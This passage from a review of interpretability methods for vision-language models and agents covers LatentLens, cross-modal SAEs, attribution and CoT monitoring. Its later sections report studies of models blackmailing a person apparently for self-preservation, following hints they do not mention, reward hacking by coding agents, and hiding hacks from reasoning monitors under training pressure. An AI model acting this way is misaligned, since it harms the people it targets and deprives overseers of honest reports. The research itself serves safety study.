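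In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare visual tokens with words in context. They first run 2.99 million short image descriptions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", through the language model and store the words' activations at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry and layer. For each visual token, LatentLens finds the most similar stored activations and returns the words they came from, with the surrounding text. The match can come from a different layer than the visual token.

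To compare the tools, Krojer and colleagues showed GPT-5 an image with a box around a patch and its neighbours, along with a tool's five best words. They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. They judged 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 84.4% of them.

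These are the averages over all layers for six existing models:

| Model | Interpretable with LatentLens |
| --- | --- |
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55% to 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33% to 35% |

The older tools mostly scored between 11% and 35%. The exception was embedding lookup on Molmo-72B, at 70%.

The judging rule is lenient and the stored descriptions are all about images, so some matches would occur by luck. In one of the models Krojer and colleagues trained, only 12% of visual tokens counted as interpretable after 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little. The same kind of model reached about 72% by the end of training, so luck explains only a small part of the high scores.

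Scores near 35% are harder to interpret. When Krojer and colleagues trained a model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, about 38% of its visual tokens still counted as interpretable. The words that passed were generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Much of the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B might come from words like these.

Even a specific, correct description doesn't show that the language model uses the information it describes. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether their descriptions predict what a model writes.

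### Why the older tools fail

Both older tools can return only vocabulary entries, which are often fragments of words. "Belfry", for example, is split into "b", "elf" and "ry". LatentLens stores whole descriptions, so it can recover the whole word.

The older tools, embedding lookup and the logit lens, also compare every layer with the same fixed vectors. Embedding lookup uses vectors for words that have not yet gone through any layer, while the logit lens uses vectors suited to the last layer. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens are most similar to text activations from the middle of the language model, such as layer 8 or 16, even before the first layer has processed them. In the nine models they trained for their main comparison, the logit lens made less than 25% of visual tokens interpretable in the lower layers. Near the end of the three models built on OLMo, it made 60% to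 80% interpretable.

The logit lens shows what the model might predict next, which can differ from what a patch contains. For a patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, was little or no better. This is expected, because the correction is trained to match the model's final prediction.

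A component common to many activations can also hide the content of an image patch. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the logit lens decoded patches as commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

Continuous input doesn't seem to be the main cause of these failures, since the logit lens has the same problems with text. It is less reliable in the early layers, and it shows next-token predictions. But when the input is text, an investigator can see that the word at that position is "couch" and won't mistake the predicted "potato" for its content, whereas a visual token has no written word to check against.

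### Whether images and text share directions

If a model uses the same directions for pictures and words, researchers can label a latent from text and use the label for images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes some neurons that respond to both visual tokens and words for the same concept, and others that respond to only one kind of input. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters examined neurons and SAE latents in LLaVA-NeXT and found that the share responding to the same concept in both images and text grew in later layers.

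A model may represent the same concept in different directions for images and text, even if one unit responds to both. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured this difference in CLIP and three similar models, which map each image or caption to a vector in a shared space. They trained one sparse autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then looked for pairs of latents, one from each, that tend to be active on matching images and captions.

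In CLIP, one such pair of latents responds to baseball. Their activations have a correlation of 0.67, but their directions are about 55 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.58). The directions in a policeman pair are 60 degrees apart. Even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the directions generally differed. Part of the difference may come from the SAEs, because retraining an SAE on the same data can also change its directions.

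This creates a problem for a single SAE trained on both images and text. If it has enough latents, it can reconstruct the vectors best by learning two for baseball, one for each kind of input. If it has too few, it may use one direction halfway between them. When the original directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the halfway direction loses a fraction

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the concept's squared strength. For baseball this is 0.21, or about a fifth.

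In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) train SAEs with a small added reward for using the same latents on a picture and its caption. The latents active on both images and text carry all of the signal that matches pictures to captions. Latents active on only one of the two account for the general separation between image and text vectors, and removing them does not reduce the vision–language models' performance.

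Lee and colleagues argue that such a reward can force different directions together. They instead keep the two SAEs separate and renumber the text latents afterwards, so that matching latents have the same number. The table shows how often a correct caption ranked first for a picture, and how often the latents were enough to assign an ImageNet photograph to the right class:

| Method | Correct caption first | ImageNet accuracy |
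| --- | --- | --- |
| One SAE | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with the reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with another alignment penalty | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching afterwards is clearly best for captions and slightly behind the best method on ImageNet. The second row does not fully test the method of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who used a different type of SAE. The two groups may also disagree less than it seems. When the picture and caption directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, a single direction halfway between them still captures 79% of the squared strength for both, so much of the concept is shared.

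### Reading images with latents learned from text

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's existing text latents to label images. Its method, VISTA, keeps the encoder and the language model frozen and trains the projector on the usual objective plus a penalty for visual tokens that the language model's text sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct badly. Researchers can then apply the labels on Neuronpedia to image patches without training or labelling a new SAE.

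To test the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active latents at each layer and asked a language model whether any of their labels matched something in the picture. The penalty about tripled the match rate when DINOv2 was the encoder and Gemma 2 2B was the language model.

The encoder has a much greater effect on whether the right patch activates a latent. Kravets and colleagues checked how often the patch that most strongly activated an object's latent was inside the box marking that object. They also edited patches in 100 photographs by subtracting the direction for an object or adding the direction for another, for example to change a cat into a dog. A judge scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description included invented details, and 2 if it worked and the description had no invented details.

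| Encoder | Patch inside the box | Average score for removal | Average score for replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 0.40 | 0.18 |

If the boxes cover a fifth of the picture on average, a randomly chosen patch would do about as well as CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor result to its training, which compares whole pictures with captions and does little to keep each object's content in its own patches. DINOv2's training helps preserve local detail. CLIP's location accuracy improved with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's.

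The penalty is also necessary for the edits. Without it, DINOv2 scored only 0.22 for removal and 0.06 for replacement. Even with it, removal can have odd results. After the researchers removed a cat from a sofa, the model described a person sitting there, apparently filling the gap.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The results of Lee and colleagues are compatible with those of Kravets and colleagues. Lee and colleagues measured the directions that encoders learn when images and text aren't required to share latents. Kravets and colleagues trained a projector to move image vectors to the existing text latents. A linear projector can turn the image direction for baseball towards the text direction, and do the same for many other concepts at once. It probably can't align all of them exactly, since networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

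Without the penalty, Kravets and colleagues also found that Gemma's text SAEs reconstructed visual tokens well only near the end of the network, and that Llama 3.1 8B's text SAEs never did. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) introduced these tests and found the same late alignment in Gemma.

This late alignment seems to contradict LatentLens, which finds meaningful words for visual tokens from the earliest layers. The discrepancy may arise because an SAE for layer 1 has learned only from layer 1 text representations, while visual tokens in early layers look more like text representations from layer 8 or 16. Applying a middle-layer SAE to visual tokens from early layers would test this.

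VISTA makes a new model easier to interpret, but using it on an existing model requires retraining the projector, which changes the model being studied. LatentLens and the separate SAEs of Lee and colleagues leave the original model unchanged, so they are better suited to studying existing models. VISTA's penalty slightly reduced performance on most benchmarks for Gemma 2 2B but improved most results for Llama 3.1 8B.

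### Ranking patches and words together

Attribution methods for these models have to divide credit between image patches and words, whose scores may be on different scales. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture, but two earlier methods rank no image patch among the ten most important inputs. Much of their ranking consists of question words, punctuation and the letters of the answer options.

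The paper's own method, VTRACE, first subtracts the average patch from every patch and the average word from every word, which leaves what distinguishes each one from others of its kind. It then estimates from the attention layers how much each token contributes directly to each later token.

It then adds up all the routes by which an input could affect the answer, including those through words the model wrote while reasoning. If $W$ contains the direct contributions and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer routes, the total is

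$$\gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum over all routes is finite because a token can affect only later tokens. In one picture, a police officer's cap was important to the answer, mostly through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Its patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution and second by the sum over all routes.

The last step puts patches and words on a common scale. VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. With $D$ for these falls, the image's contribution is

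$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\right)$$

and the text's contribution is the rest of $D_{\text{both}}$. Suppose the falls are 6 for the image, 2 for the text and 10 for both. The image's contribution is then 7 and the text's is 3. If the patch scores add up to 20 and the word scores to 60, VTRACE multiplies every patch score by 7, which makes the totals 140 and 60.

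This makes the totals comparable, but a patch and a word are still units of different sizes. If 176 patches share 70% of the credit and 30 words share 30%, the average patch gets 0.4% and the average word 1%. Cutting the same picture into smaller patches would lower the average per patch further. Whether a patch ranks above a word therefore depends partly on how the encoder divides the picture.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks, removing inputs in VTRACE's order reduced the probability of the original response faster than the best earlier method did. The area under the deletion curve was 18.0% lower on average. Leaving out parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from:

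| Version | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.187 |
| Without the common scale | 0.200 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.200 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.273 |

Tracing indirect routes matters most, and the common scale adds a smaller gain. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, because the test and the method both replace words with padding tokens. Deletion in general also produces unnatural inputs.

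Other methods avoid the comparison by scoring only patches. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit lens to score every patch for one word in the model's answer. The logit lens's usual errors matter less here because the method compares scores for the same word across patches. If a comma scores 12 on every patch, while "cow" scores 3 on the cow and 1 elsewhere, the top word is always a comma, but the map for "cow" still shows the animal.

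These maps tend to break into scattered spots and can pick up patterns from earlier words in the answer. Liang and colleagues reduce the scatter by processing the picture at three sizes, which puts the patch boundaries in different places, and averaging the maps. They reduce the influence of earlier words by subtracting the part of the map that resembles those words' maps. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the 30% of the picture that the map ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the chosen word by 2.403, compared with 2.182 for the best earlier method. The word therefore kept about 9% of its original probability instead of 11%. The averaging relies on a resized picture still showing the same thing, and text has no equally simple equivalent of resizing.

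### Synthesising images through a language model

When a language model accepts images, feature visualization no longer needs a search over tokens. An optimiser can instead change the pixels in small steps, using the gradient of a unit's activation, backpropagated through the language model, the projector and the encoder.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, made pictures for directions learned from text. For "Jupiter", they took the word's activation at a chosen layer and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. They then optimised a picture so that the average activation of its patches pointed in the same direction, giving more weight to patches near the centre and to those that already matched that direction.

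Optimising the pixels alone could produce adversarial patterns, as it does with image classifiers. Wybitul and colleagues therefore build each picture from components at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, and optimise them together. They also shift the picture and add noise during optimisation.

One study tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5, which played no part in optimising the pictures, was told each picture's category and asked to name what it showed. At layer 1, it recognised more than 70% of the seasons, 50% of the animals, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer.

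The hint makes some categories much easier. There are only four seasons, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals, so they are the best evidence that text and image directions already correspond in the first layer.

In Gemma's middle layers, the method failed for nearly every category. A separate test may explain this. At roughly layers 15 to 22, the directions for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit, so even a perfect optimiser might produce something other than an apple. InternVL 3 8B did not have this problem, so the failure depends on the model and the optimisation target, not on whether the input is continuous. Failure to produce a recognisable picture doesn't prove that a model lacks a shared direction, because the optimiser may have missed it.

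GPT-5 recognised many pictures that people would find hard to identify. GPT-5's recognition is enough to test whether directions correspond, but not to help a person understand an unknown unit. Wybitul and colleagues also chose concepts whose meaning they already knew. They suggest applying the method to SAE latents, but many latents in language models, such as the one that raises the probability of tokens beginning with R, have no obvious visual counterpart.

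Some of the synthesised pictures show words describing the concept instead of the object itself. These words are in effect short prompts drawn in pixels, which an optimiser can adjust gradually, unlike tokens.

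## Interpreting agents

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. By the tenth step, the input holds the user's instructions, everything the model wrote in the first nine steps and everything the tools returned, sometimes including screenshots. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these pieces into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and retrieved memories.

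So the model wrote part of its own input, and its earlier requests determined much of the rest.

### A run with one edit

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The test expects an invoice with three lines of 10.004 each to total 30.01, but the program returns 30.00.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Opens the file that computes totals | Code that rounds each line and then adds them up |
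| Search | Writes that rounding every line loses a cent, so it should round the sum instead, and looks for other uses of the code | A tax report that uses the same code, with a comment that the law requires rounding line by line |
| Edit | Changes the code to round only the sum | Confirmation |
| Test | Runs the test | A pass |

The edit makes the test pass but probably breaks the tax report. An investigator wants to know why the agent made it despite the comment. Claims about what each of the four methods could reveal here are inferred from studies of single prompts and have not been tested on agents.

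Feature visualization would start from a latent that is active during the edit and search for text that activates it. If the latent responds to the word "round", a short prompt is enough. But if it responds to going ahead despite a warning, the text must be a whole history containing a warning, a plan that conflicts with it and an action. If that history had 10,000 tokens instead of 12, a standard EPO run would process 768 million tokens, although reusing the computation for unchanged opening text would reduce this. Searches that never recovered a two-token password seem unlikely to find such a history. They could also produce a history that the agent would never reach, because the thoughts in it no longer follow from the tool results. Screenshots make the search a little easier, since an optimiser can adjust their pixels gradually.

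Collecting examples requires a corpus of runs. Runs of one agent repeat the same instructions and tool formats, which could appear among the top examples of many unrelated units. A window of 32 tokens around the edit would also show a line of code and leave out the comment about the law.

When the agent makes the edit, earlier tool results are ordinary input text, so attribution can score every token in the history. But the search result exists only because the agent wrote a query, and no gradient leads from the result back through the search program to that query. Gradients also don't pass through the sampling step that picked each of the agent's own words. Attribution would probably assign most of the edit's score to the agent's sentence about rounding. The Attribution Contract allows that sentence to be held fixed, but doing so would leave out how the agent came to write it.

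An SAE needs no gradient through the tools. It could show whether a latent for legal requirements is active on the comment and still active during the edit. To find out whether the latent affects what the agent does, the investigator has to change it and let the agent continue. The agent may then call different tools.

Researchers have also trained SAEs on agents that control robots or play games. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a top-k SAE with 2,048 latents, 64 active at a time, to 500 task attempts and looks for latents associated with success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies policies in which a position can be an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the upcoming movement. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play a puzzle game, the Game of Hidden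 Rules. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards latents for predicting the agent's actions, which should favour latents relevant to behaviour.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that tools such as the logit lens rely on a discrete output vocabulary that people can read. Robot movements have no such vocabulary, so language models are easier to inspect in this respect. Applying the robot and game studies to a coding agent is again an inference. A latent associated with failed runs may not cause the failures. In a coding agent, it might just respond to the word "error" in tool results.

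### Following influence through the agent's own text

CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz present in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces an output back through the text that the model wrote on the way to it. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated token or sentence and scores everything before it, including the model's own words. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the influences on each sentence sum to 1. If row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the influences on sentence $i$, the influence over all routes is

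$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

This is the sum that VTRACE uses for images and text, with $\gamma$ set to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the edit draws 60% on the agent's sentence about rounding, 30% on the search result and 10% on the user's request. That sentence in turn draws 80% on the file and 20% on the request.

| Input | Direct influence on the edit | Influence over all routes |
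| --- | --- | --- |
| File | 0 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Search result | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| User's request | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 |

The file has no direct influence but the largest total, because it led the agent to the sentence behind the edit.

Two features of the method would cause trouble with agents. Its graph has links only into text that the model generated, so nothing connects the agent's query to the search result. The method also sets negative scores to zero, which would hide a warning that made the edit less likely. Walker and Ewetz drop these scores because they make the sums unstable and cancel one another out, and they report that keeping them makes attributions less faithful.

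CAGE was tested on single prompts without tools, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test measured coverage on school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40% on average.

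That average combines a mean gain of 87% for the two attribution methods that started with the lowest coverage and 9% for the other three. The largest gain took coverage from 0.196 to 0.458, which still leaves more than half of the relevant sentences outside the range. Spreading the attribution evenly also raises coverage, whether or not the model relied on the sentences equally. The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE won all 80 main comparisons, with average improvements of 11% on factual tasks and 16% on mathematics.

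Qian and colleagues tested attribution on agents. They replay a finished run piece by piece and record the log-probability of the final action after each piece. Each piece's score is how much it raises that log-probability. They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring pieces by how much the action's log-probability falls without it and how well the sentence alone supports the action.

In one of the researchers' runs, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring piece was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. That message is a plausible cause, but the evidence consists of eight runs, all by Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers constructed these runs, and constructed runs are likely to have clearer causes than ordinary ones.

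The scores also depend on the order of events. In the invoice example, the sentence about rounding would probably raise the edit's probability most because it announces the edit. The file that prompted the sentence would score lower. CAGE corrects for this but the replay method does not, so it would be useful to test the two together on real runs.

Many agents run on closed models, which provide no gradients and sometimes no probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues train separate networks on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. They study single prompts and describe their results as observational rather than causal.

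### Resampling a sentence

A more direct way to test a sentence's influence is to let the model continue without it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generate 100 continuations that keep a sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second group, they use only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and they compare the final answers of the two groups. The model writes new reasoning from that point, whereas in the ICE researchers' removal test on reasoning, they delete a sentence and ask for the answer again.

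The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, which wrote 20 solutions to 10 mathematics problems without tools. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that recall a fact or compute something. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, the sentences that compute something appeared to matter most.

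One problem shows why the two tests disagree. The model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and for several sentences its reasoning was leading to the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and from then on the model's continuations reached the right answer, 19, much more often. Asking the model for an immediate answer at that point doesn't reveal this change, because it has not yet done the conversion.

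Resampling takes a lot of computation. These solutions average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the length of the solution, requires roughly 30 million tokens per solution. With agents, each continuation also needs its own copy of the files and tools as they stood at that step, because it may run a different search or edit a different file. This is feasible for a coding agent in a sealed environment, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

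In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) study a more agent-like scenario, in which a model can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. They present it as a single prompt and resample the reasoning of four models. The models often restate a removed sentence later in different words, so the researchers resample until its content no longer reappears. Statements that the model's survival comes first disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

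Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisation. Their experiment shows that writing the motive down matters little, but it cannot rule out a motive that operates without being written down. Another of their experiments shows that a model can be influenced by something it doesn't mention. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added progressively longer openings of each solution to a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers rose gradually with the length of the opening, so the hint had biased many small steps. Hinted solutions also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

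Handwritten changes are a poor test. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at the same point reduced blackmail by up to 100%. So a fluent edit can still be unlike anything the model would write there. For the invoice agent, inserting "this may be illegal" by hand could make legal concerns look unimportant when they are not.

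### Finding the step that caused a failure

A separate line of research looks for the step at which a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs on tasks such as browsing websites and reading documents, each labelled with the earliest error that caused the failure. In the original tests, GPT-4o was best at identifying the responsible agent when it saw the whole log, but better at identifying the exact step when it saw the log one step at a time.

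Current models still miss the step about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, compared prompting with linear probes, which they trained to recognise the failing step from a model's activations at the end of each step. Short runs average 9 steps and long runs 29:

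| Model and method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best prompt | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |

The percentages fit a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long runs amounts to a single run.

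Zheng and colleagues take the probe results to mean that the small models represent the failing step internally but do not state it. Unlike the prompts, though, the probes were trained on labelled failures, so part of the gain may come from regularities in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur. A second experiment gives the claim more support. The researchers found attention heads that tend to focus on the failing step, took a vote across these heads, and pushed the model's output towards the winning step's number. For all seven small models, on both short and long runs, this located the exact step more often than any of the prompts did, although finding the right heads still required labels.

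These measurements use agents' transcripts, but the activations come from the model that reads the transcript, not the agent that produced it. The measurements can therefore show where a run went wrong without showing what caused the agent's mistake.

People can disagree even about which step went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that runs can have hundreds of steps and that labels are costly and often ambiguous. In the invoice run, one person might blame the sentence about rounding and another the edit that followed the legal comment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for multiple perspectives and grades the judge's reasons. But the invoice run would not count as a failure, because the test passed. Qian and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of an agent that issues a refund when the customer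 only asked about a late delivery.

### Reading the agent's reasoning as an explanation

The quickest explanation of the edit is the agent's preceding statement that rounding each line loses a cent. This statement is in the agent's input when it makes the edit, so it may well be part of the cause. But it omits the legal comment, and the text doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the comment or disregarded it. One test is to delete the comment from the search result and let the agent continue many times. If the agent makes the same edit equally often with and without the comment, the comment had little effect on the decision.

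Written reasoning is still valuable evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested its value for detecting reward hacking, in which coding agents exploit flaws in how their work is graded. A second model that read the agent's reasoning caught this far more effectively than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way.

Training can make the reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from a safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), of a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning:

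| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone judging the model by its words would have thought it was cheating much less, when it was cheating more. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Even at the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, it mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the fall in mentions. This was a small training run, not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to agents in use.

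Future agents may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If a model reasons this way, monitors have less text to read and investigators have fewer sentences to resample, so investigators would have to rely more on activations.
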